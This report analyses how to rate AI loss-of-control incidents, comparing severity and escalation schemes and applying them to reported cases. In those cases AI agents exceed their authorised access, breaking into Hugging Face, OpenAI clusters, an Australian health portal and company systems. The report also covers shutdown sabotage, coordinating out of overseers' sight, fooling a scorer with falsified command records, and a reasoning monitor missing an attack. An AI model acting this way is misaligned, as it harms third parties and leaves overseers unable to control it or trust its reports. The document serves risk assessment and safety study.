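The Observatory applies "loss of control" to a gym assistant that jumped a queue, while other writers reserve the term for the end of human civilisation. Official definitions also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent once wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. This would count as loss of control under the EU wording but not under the report's, because people easily regained control of the agent.

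Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees instead of a single definition.

| Degree | Description | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Costs below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain | Costs above about $1.4 billion |
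| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

A review of 130 works on AI risk found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 contained enough detail to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one is a large war. Extinction may be over-represented because its cost can be estimated with little further detail, whereas a scenario about a bank failure has to specify the bank, the country and how long the trouble lasts.

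The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the assessment used a threshold of $100 million. Because Apollo's scheme uses the higher threshold, an agent's theft of $1 billion from a group of banks would count as a deviation under that scheme, but as level 4, severe, on the MIT scale.

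In principle the degrees combine severity with persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage, and to stop the process it has already set in motion. The distinction between these two kinds of stopping is useful for banks. Staff can cancel an agent's credentials in a minute, but that will not stop customers who have begun withdrawing their savings because of something the agent did.

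Unfortunately, the scheme loses this distinction when the team puts numbers on it. Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for severity and for persistence, and they enter the same estimate for both. Every scenario therefore sits on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. The position on each axis, from 0 to 100, is

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

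so that each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, which is 71. None of them is a deviation, so the category that covers the small incidents of real life has no example on the chart.

Cost is also a poor measure of how hard an agent is to control. An agent with permission to trade could lose $2 billion in a few minutes, then stop when somebody switched it off. Judged by cost, this would be bounded loss of control, even though the agent was easy to contain. Another agent might copy itself to servers that nobody can find and then do nothing for a year. This would cost almost nothing, so it would count as a deviation, like the incidents with the ledger agent and the gym assistant. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact and that better measures may exist. The written definitions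 are more useful than the dollar figures because they refer to how hard an event is to contain.

### Warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. An analyst first lists indicators, which are behaviours that would signal the danger, then looks for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

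The seven indicators are scheming, manipulating people, deception, self-preservation (such as avoiding shutdown), acquiring resources without authorisation, competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, and gradually drifting away from what the developers intended. The evidence for all seven feeds into one overall level, similar to a government's national terrorism threat level.

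| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No indications in research, testing or live use |
| 1 Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 High | Consistent patterns across live systems, two or more indicators together, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
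| 4 Severe | Widespread incidents in live use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 Emergency | Control has failed, corrections do not work and harm is widespread; or a system is pursuing its own aims, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

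The level depends heavily on where a behaviour appears. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage in follow-up tests, though some models still did it. Taken alone, this experiment supports only level 1, because it was done in a laboratory. The ledger agent's behaviour was less dramatic, but it occurred in a working bank and combined deception with unauthorised access. Finding two indicators in the same system meets one of the criteria for level 3.

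Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now, but they report that all seven indicators have appeared in live deployments as well as in research, which rules out levels 0 and 1. The Observatory's reports seem to support at least level 3, if posts on X are accepted as evidence.

Whether the world has reached level 4 depends on how one reads the criteria, which are joined by "and/or". If any one criterion is enough, a single case of strategic concealment would meet the threshold, and METR's five hardest-to-detect incidents might qualify. If several must be met together, incidents must also be widespread and have caused measurable harm. This ambiguity is a serious flaw in a system people are meant to use to decide when to strengthen their safeguards.

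Timing is another difficulty. The report acknowledges that by level 4, companies may already have deployed the systems at scale, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. A bank or an armed force that waited for level 4 before limiting its agents could be too late.

### When an incident needs an international response

A national warning level does not tell a government what to do about a particular incident. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, set out the full test behind the ten trial cases mentioned earlier, which decides whether other countries need to be involved. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An assessor works through them in this order:

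1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident in scope, or does it belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents that assessors should judge together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the severity reach level 4 on the MIT scale?
6. Could it spread across borders, so that containing it requires cooperation?
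7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries may share?

The test has three possible outcomes: escalation, which starts an international response; an alert, which passes on information or offers help to a country that lacks the capacity to respond; and no international action. A near miss leads to an alert at most, unless it has already met one of the conditions for escalation.

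*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, gives three examples of incidents that call for immediate escalation, before any damage is considered: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which allow anyone who holds them to run it); and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. The paper's reasons are that the time to intervene is short and that no single organisation can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may know that somebody has stolen its model but have no way to find out what the thief does with it.

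At this step, an incident is escalated if the agent is out of control, however little harm it has done. An agent that escaped its developer's control and sat idle in a bank's network would be escalated immediately, even if it caused no loss. The ledger agent's incident would not be escalated at this step, because the developer and the bank could still switch the agent off. The later questions on severity, spread and irreversible harm would not trigger anything either, but the incident might lead to an alert at the end if other banks used the same agent.

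Uncertain cases start with a high provisional rating if the harm may be irreversible. Gomez and colleagues take the reasoning from environmental economics: keeping options open is valuable while the consequences of an event remain unclear, and irreversible harm permanently removes options. An unnecessary alarm wastes some time and causes some embarrassment, but officials can lower the rating later. This seems sensible for a rare emergency, though a government that received such alarms every week would probably stop paying attention.

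Five of the ten trial cases led to escalation. One was an espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. Two were propaganda operations linked to Russian military intelligence, and the other two were the deepfake and chatbot cases.

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, the database of a platform for AI agents was exposed. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Of the ten incidents, this one came closest to an agent acting without direction, though investigators had not identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

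The remaining three cases led to no action. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a school shooting case, OpenAI had allegedly failed to pass on warning signs from a user's conversations, so its AI was a missed chance to detect the danger rather than a cause of it. The last case concerned the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which was outside the scope of the test.

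These trials exposed several gaps, most of them in existing rules. Requirements to confirm harm before reporting it can delay an alarm until the damage is irreversible. Rules written for single incidents miss cumulative harms like those in the deepfake and chatbot cases. Some harms are continuing conditions, with no beginning that anyone could report. For example, OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of risk such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Officials can hardly apply other thresholds in the first hours of a crisis because they are worded in legal terms, such as an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

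Missing information is harder to fix than bad wording. AI developers are usually the first to see signs of trouble, but they have the least incentive to report them. Companies also have to share data to spot the same fault in several companies' models. Sharing data would not have exposed the Russian propaganda campaigns, which left no trace in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors. In finance, an attack could similarly look normal to the AI company and suspicious only to the banks.

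The trial covered just ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. Only the espionage campaign resembles an intrusion into a bank or a military network, so the trial offers little evidence about how the test would work on such intrusions.

### Whether a bank or a military network changes the rating

| Scheme | What it measures | Who applies it | Does the type of system change the rating? |
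|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overreach and deception axes | How far an agent knowingly exceeded its scope, and how well it hid this | METR, with a language model for placement within tiers | Not directly, though stronger defences can raise the overreach score |
| Apollo Research's degrees | Severity and persistence, with cost as a stand-in for both | Apollo, on published scenarios; intended for policymakers | Only if it changes the cost |
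| IST's warning levels | How widespread and serious the signs of lost control are | Intended for AI companies and policymakers; IST plans to keep monitoring | Only at level 5, which mentions critical infrastructure |
| International escalation test | Whether an incident needs action by several countries | Its designers, in trials; intended for governments and developers | Sector is not a criterion, but military use may be out of scope |

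Gomez and colleagues rejected the affected sector as a criterion because, in their view, an incident at severity level 4 deserves the same response in any sector. They also rejected the attacker's intent, since officials rarely know it at the start, and international health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

Ignoring the sector is reasonable once the harm is known, because $200 million is the same loss in a bank as in a supermarket chain. It works less well for potential harm. If one agent stops just short of entering a payment network and another just short of entering a library catalogue, neither has hurt anyone, and neither near miss can be rated higher than an alert on its own, even though most people would want to hear about the payment network first.

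A government could exclude an incident caused by an army's own logistics agent at the second question, whatever the damage. If a civilian company's agent broke into the same logistics system, the incident would probably remain in scope because the army was not using the AI, and the government might escalate it immediately if the agent had evaded its developer's control. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, but they note that countries disagree about whether such rules should cover military and national security matters, so the answer would depend on which government applied the test.

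A more informative record would state both the agent's conduct and the layer of the system it reached. For the ledger agent, the record might read "used another person's credential, lied to its user, reached the core ledger with power to change balances". A bank could then see that the agent's conduct was moderately bad, that it caused no harm, and that the potential harm was as large as the balances it could have changed.

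## The Hugging Face attack, rated by damage done and damage possible

The Hugging Face attack is a good case for trying such a record because two detailed accounts of it exist. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, published a technical report on August 26, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their text.

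The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators admit that they might not have noticed if the model had lied, and they are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident.

### What the agents were trying to do

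On July 7, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was instructed to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by attacking a target program through one specified flaw and no other method. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

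Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% cannot be solved in the intended way. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found this message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

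The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate correct flags without touching their targets, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. But the agents had read a paper describing the test and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI did not use such a check, but the agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool it.

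Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this effort, and that most agents broke into Hugging Face to find clues about the scorer. An AI-run analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues' account seems better supported because they traced the messages that led to the attack, though they had no time to check the analysis of motives carefully.

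Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack, so it was undirected action. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### When each company noticed

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet from a training environment | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and message-board activity at around this time |
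| June 26 to July 4 | Held administrator access to the software server, which failed under their traffic | OpenAI staff linked a June 27 alert to the test and advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 5 to 7 | Lost their first message board when OpenAI rebuilt the server | OpenAI found the takeover, fixed the flaw and resumed cyber tests |
| July 8 to 10 | Reached the internet again, set up a new board and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | No alarm |
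| July 11 to 12 | Broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access | No alarm at OpenAI |
| July 13 | Lost their remaining access | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 16 to 17 | | Hugging Face announced an attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| July 20 to 21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

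OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. It made the connection three days later, nine days after the first break-in, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI's network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack.

The attack had also slowed before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably stopped them, since the agents' reasoning showed no sign that they expected to run out of time. Nobody has suggested that this process was a response to the attack. The slowdown therefore looks like luck, which matters when rating how close the incident came to something worse.

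### Realised harm and access obtained

The harm is easier to list than to price.

| Realised harm | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Agents copied four private code repositories, two private archives of test material and some rows from private datasets | Partial: the METR and Redwood investigators saw agents sharing private records and code, but did not measure the extent |
| Agents placed some of the private material in public repositories, part of it encrypted | None published on the extent |
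| Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild a core cluster (a group of connected servers) | Hugging Face's own account |
| OpenAI lost a software server to an outage and later had to rebuild a research cluster | None published |

Neither company reported any deaths, stolen money or lasting destruction of data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that Hugging Face rebuilt its cluster, citing the company's technical report. He said the report described agents that kept restarting themselves across 11 machines, so deleting individual copies would not have removed them.

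The access was much more serious than the harm.

| Access obtained | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Power to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, with full control of at least one machine | None published on the extent, apart from Hugging Face's own investigation |
| Administrator-level access to one cluster and the power to start privileged software in another | As above |
| Credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, production database, code store and internal messaging | As above |
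| Power to change a private code repository; agents proposed a change that never reached a released product | Partial: the investigators examined the proposal and its misleading description |
| Administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on July 19, and 956 stored secrets | None published |

The incident in the last row deserves more attention than it has had. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster included some running on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later flagship. They used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software server. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also opened connections that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data, and regards this intrusion as separate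 from the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The METR and Redwood investigation stopped at July 13, and its terms excluded the extent of the security breach. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate "key findings", but its report does not specify whether these included the takeover of the cluster. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that everything she knew about the takeover came from OpenAI's report, and that she did not know what the agents could have done with the cluster.

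No cost has been published, so any rating of the realised harm is a guess. If 40 engineers at the two companies spent 15 working days on the response, at $1,000 a day each, the cost would be $600,000, which is level 2 (minor) on the MIT harm scale. Twice as much work would make it level 3. The outside investigators alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free, so a total in the low millions would not be surprising. Neither level accounts for anything in the second table, and METR's tiers would not show the importance of those items either, because they rate conduct.

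### How the nuclear industry rates a near miss

Other industries have had to rate events that did little damage but could have done a lot. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, runs from level 0, for events with no safety significance, to level 7, for a major accident such as Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are classed as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents.

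An assessor rates the event separately for its effects on people and the environment, for damage to radiation barriers inside the facility, and for the loss of defence in depth. Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, so that one failure cannot cause an accident by itself. The event's final rating is the highest of the three. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain damaged safety systems without releasing radiation but was still rated level 3.

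For nuclear facilities other than operating power reactors, the assessor rates the loss of defence in depth as follows:

1. Work out the INES level of the accident that would have happened if every layer had failed.
2. Count the independent layers that were still working.
3. Read the basic rating from the table below.
4. Consider adding one level if a single cause disabled several layers, if procedures were inadequate or if the event exposed a poor safety culture. The result cannot exceed the highest figure in its column.

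| Layers still working | Worst accident at level 5–7 | Worst accident at level 3–4 | Worst accident at level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

INES levels 4 and above require actual consequences, so a near miss can score no higher than 3, however terrible the accident would have been. INES still gives different ratings to near misses that the OECD's scheme would all class as "serious hazards".

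The fourth step fits the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI's sandboxes had several protections, but too many of them depended on the same software server. Agents used that server to reach the internet, find one another and pass on stolen credentials. An INES assessor would see this as a single cause that disabled several layers. The warnings of June and early July would also count. The staff who handled the takeover on July 5 removed the flaw and restarted testing two days later, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents had been communicating.

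The comparison fails at the first step. Engineers know how much radioactive material a plant contains, so they know the most it could release. Nobody has a comparable figure for an agent holding a company's credentials, because the potential harm depends on what else those credentials give access to.

### How airlines do it

Airlines receive thousands of reports of minor events and need a quick way to find the ones that came close to disaster. In 2010, a working group called Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) published a method for this, the event risk classification. It has two questions:

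1. If this event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that outcome?

The answers to the two questions give a score.

| Most credible outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
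| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor: minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. The scores help safety staff decide what to investigate first, and they are not estimates of loss. "Most credible" excludes far-fetched outcomes. Almost any fault on an aircraft could end in a crash if enough other things went wrong, so asking for the worst imaginable outcome would give nearly every report the same answer.

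### The same questions for Hugging Face and for a bank

ARMS defines its outcomes by injuries and damage to aircraft. For a computer intrusion, we substitute assumed financial losses of less than $1 million for a minor outcome, $1 million to $100 million for a major one, and more than $100 million for a catastrophic one. The comparison uses an imaginary bank with two million customers.

| | Hugging Face | Imaginary bank |
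|---|---|---|
| Access | Fact: administrator-level access to some production systems | Assumption: the same access, to servers that process customers' documents |
| Agents' aim | Finding: mainly information about a test | Assumption: the same |
| Most credible escalation | Assumption: several days of disruption and a large leak of customers' private data | Assumption: no payments for two days |
| Cost | Assumption: $20 million | Assumption: $120 million |
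| Outcome | Major | Catastrophic |
| Remaining barriers | Judgement: limited | Assumption: effective |
| ARMS score | 21 | 50 |

The agents could credibly have disrupted Hugging Face, since their traffic had already brought down OpenAI's software server by accident on July 4. A harmful change to software that other companies download from Hugging Face would have been worse, but it seems less credible because the agents' proposed change was closed without being released and they had no evident reason to harm Hugging Face's users.

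Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, which supports rating the barriers "limited" rather than anything worse. Someone who gives more weight to the lucky stop on July 12 could reasonably choose "minimal", which would raise the score from 21 to 101.

The bank's $120 million includes $80 million in customer losses, assuming that each of two million customers loses $20 a day for two days through late wages, fees and missed sales. The other $40 million is the bank's assumed spending on rebuilding systems and checking its records. The barriers are a separate network for payments, with its own credentials, and a standby system that can take over.

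Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the result. If each customer loses $10 a day instead of $20, the total falls to $80 million, the outcome is rated major and the score drops to 10, less than half of Hugging Face's. If the loss stays at $120 million but the payment network is poorly separated, the barriers are rated limited and the score rises to 102. With minimal barriers it would be 502. The bank could be a milder case than Hugging Face or a far more serious one, depending largely on defences that the July attack did not test.

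The collapse of a large bank would be much worse than a two-day stoppage, but it depends on too many further assumptions to count as the most credible outcome.

ARMS uses these two questions only for events that have happened. It has a separate assessment for hypothetical dangers, which also covers how often the triggering event would occur and how well barriers would stop it from developing. Nobody has the data to answer those questions for agents breaking into banks, so the bank's score of 50 doesn't measure how likely they are to get in.

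### What the investigators said about severity

Neither report places the attack on a severity scale. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to consider whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and a critical shift for computer security. In the same report, OpenAI also describes the agents' behaviour as an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different answers about how soon to expect another such attack.

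Cotra went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calling the agents' motives "significantly closer to AI takeover, or just much more harmful actions" than those seen six months earlier. Earlier agents had cheated over minutes or hours, while these pursued projects for days. They gathered credentials and internet access in case they were useful later, often without a specific plan. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

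In her view, the most important mitigating factor was that the agents barely thought about people. They put great effort into fooling an automated scorer, and at least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of commands, but the agents rarely tried to hide from human investigators. On July 19, after taking over OpenAI's cluster, they were so conspicuous that security staff soon stopped them.

Cotra doubts that this would hold in other conditions. The agents planned around an automated scorer because they had read a paper describing one. If the paper had said that people would check for cheating, she thinks the agents would probably have put similar effort into deceiving people. They might have limited their traffic to avoid attention, or read staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed. She thought agents capable of a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company might already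 exist, and were likely within six months unless security improved dramatically.

These are the informed guesses of a researcher who studies how AI systems could escape control. The transcripts support her description of what the agents did. Her account of what quieter agents would have done is plausible, but nobody has tested it. OpenAI has withdrawn the main model, so outside researchers cannot rerun the test with a different paper for the agents to read.

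### How far the case extends to banks

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in a bank's systems would have helped them do so, which is a good reason to doubt that they would have emptied accounts if they had gained access to a bank. A few also showed restraint. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security).

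But restraint seldom changed what the agents did, and none alerted a human, although a handful considered it. An agent with a harmless aim can still do harm, as the outage on July 4 showed. Cotra found no particular evidence that the hacking theme of ExploitGym had caused the misconduct, and thought the impossible tasks mattered more. OpenAI's report partly supports her view. In May, an agent that lacked a file for a protein task used someone else's exposed credential to search for it on Hugging Face. Agents at a bank could also face impossible tasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts when one is missing records.

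An agent's own motive matters much less in cases of misuse, because a criminal directing equally capable agents could supply the aim that these agents lacked. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt such groups of agents and calls this a credible near-term threat to companies. It also recommends wider use of AI for defence, which it has a commercial interest in selling, but the warning does not depend on that.

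Another objection is that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards. In its preliminary experiments, agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software from its commercial products. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

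These results are a strong reason not to treat the July agents as typical of the ones a bank might buy. But they come only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards. Criminals would also have no reason to keep the safeguards on. Even with them on, it is hard to say how much a hundredfold reduction would limit the damage. Such a reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven. Those seven might achieve nothing, because most agents joined only after seeing others succeed. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% once one of them had confirmed a way in. But a few could be enough, because a single agent found both the first working credentials and that first way in.

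OpenAI's description of a rare combination of events is less persuasive, because there were four episodes. Agents reached the internet without permission in May, took over the software server in June, attacked Hugging Face in July and then took over OpenAI's cluster, partly with a different model. But the episodes shared a weak point in the software server, so they are better evidence of one badly protected research environment than of four independent failures.

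The best argument against extrapolating from this attack to banks is that banks are built differently. Hugging Face exists to accept and process files from strangers, which gives an intruder many places to start. A bank's core ledger accepts instructions from far fewer sources, and banks separate office systems, payments and settlement in a way that has no close equivalent at Hugging Face. Neither report shows that the agents could have crossed that separation.

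Still, some of the conditions that helped the agents also exist in banks. The agents began with credentials that users had carelessly left online, and combined weaknesses that might have looked minor on their own. Over a weekend, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A bank that relies on staff to notice an intrusion on Monday morning could lose much of the benefit of its separate layers.

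The July 19 intrusion may be a better guide to attacks on well-defended companies than the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had a security team and had dealt with a takeover of the same server two weeks earlier. But the agents entered a research cluster that was already running their tests, an advantage that a bank would not knowingly give them. Only OpenAI and its advisers can know whether the 956 secrets gave access to anything comparable to a bank's ledger.

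## Other incidents involving governments, banks and companies

The Hugging Face attack prompted AI companies to search their records for similar events, and they found several earlier break-ins. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the systems they entered. Spies and criminals have also directed agents against banks and governments, but much less is public about those attacks.

### An Australian health portal and US government websites

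In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

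| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI had documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a government address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| September 11 | Government security staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirmed that the flaw existed | 88 |
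| September 24 | The government told the public | 97 |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent could run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, taken credentials, deleted data or kept its access. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

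This would be level 1 (negligible) on the MIT harm scale. Other recent breaches in Australia did far more damage. A late-July breach at the energy company Origin exposed the card and bank details of about 900,000 people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

An intruder who can give a server instructions can often do more than read statistics, so the access could have led to more harm than it did. How much more depends on what the server connects to. The portal was an old, standalone system, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, so the potential harm was probably modest too.

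The evidence for this case is better than for most, because the victim's staff confirmed the flaw and the Australian Signals Directorate assisted a forensic investigation. The assurance about patients' records came from OpenAI's review. The government's systems never detected the intrusion, and officials learned of it only from OpenAI. Banks monitor their ledgers much more closely than anyone monitors a statistics portal, though many also have old servers that get little attention.

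OpenAI's agents also misused several US government websites. One agent found login details online and used them to get data from the Census Bureau, and others reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Transluce, an AI security firm, found that another agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed the first two cases, was still investigating the third, and said none of them amounted to a breach. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the data were public, and the other two agencies reported no sign of harm.

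Transluce also found suspicious activity involving websites associated with the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It could not establish whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Even if they were, activity involving a Navy website would not mean that the agents had access to weapons.

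### Security tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own, and it found four security tests in which Claude models had broken into systems belonging to real organisations. Each test asked the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. An outside company had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

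| Model | What it reached and did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records | No |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | Yes, once it recognised that the target was real |
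| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It tried to, but a misconfiguration prevented it from ending the task |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which had happened in January and became known only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It has notified the affected organisations and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

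The Mythos 5 incident is the most relevant to finance. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. These attempts failed, and the sum involved would have been tiny. But they suggest that an agent pursuing a test score may try to obtain money as a means to that end, even when its task has nothing to do with money.

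Anthropic first said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, but it later withdrew this explanation as too confident. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. The model kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

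The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. More encouragingly, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked authorisation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

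Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The filters shipped with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it misclassified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A bank that relied on an agent's written reasoning to judge its conduct could make the same mistake.

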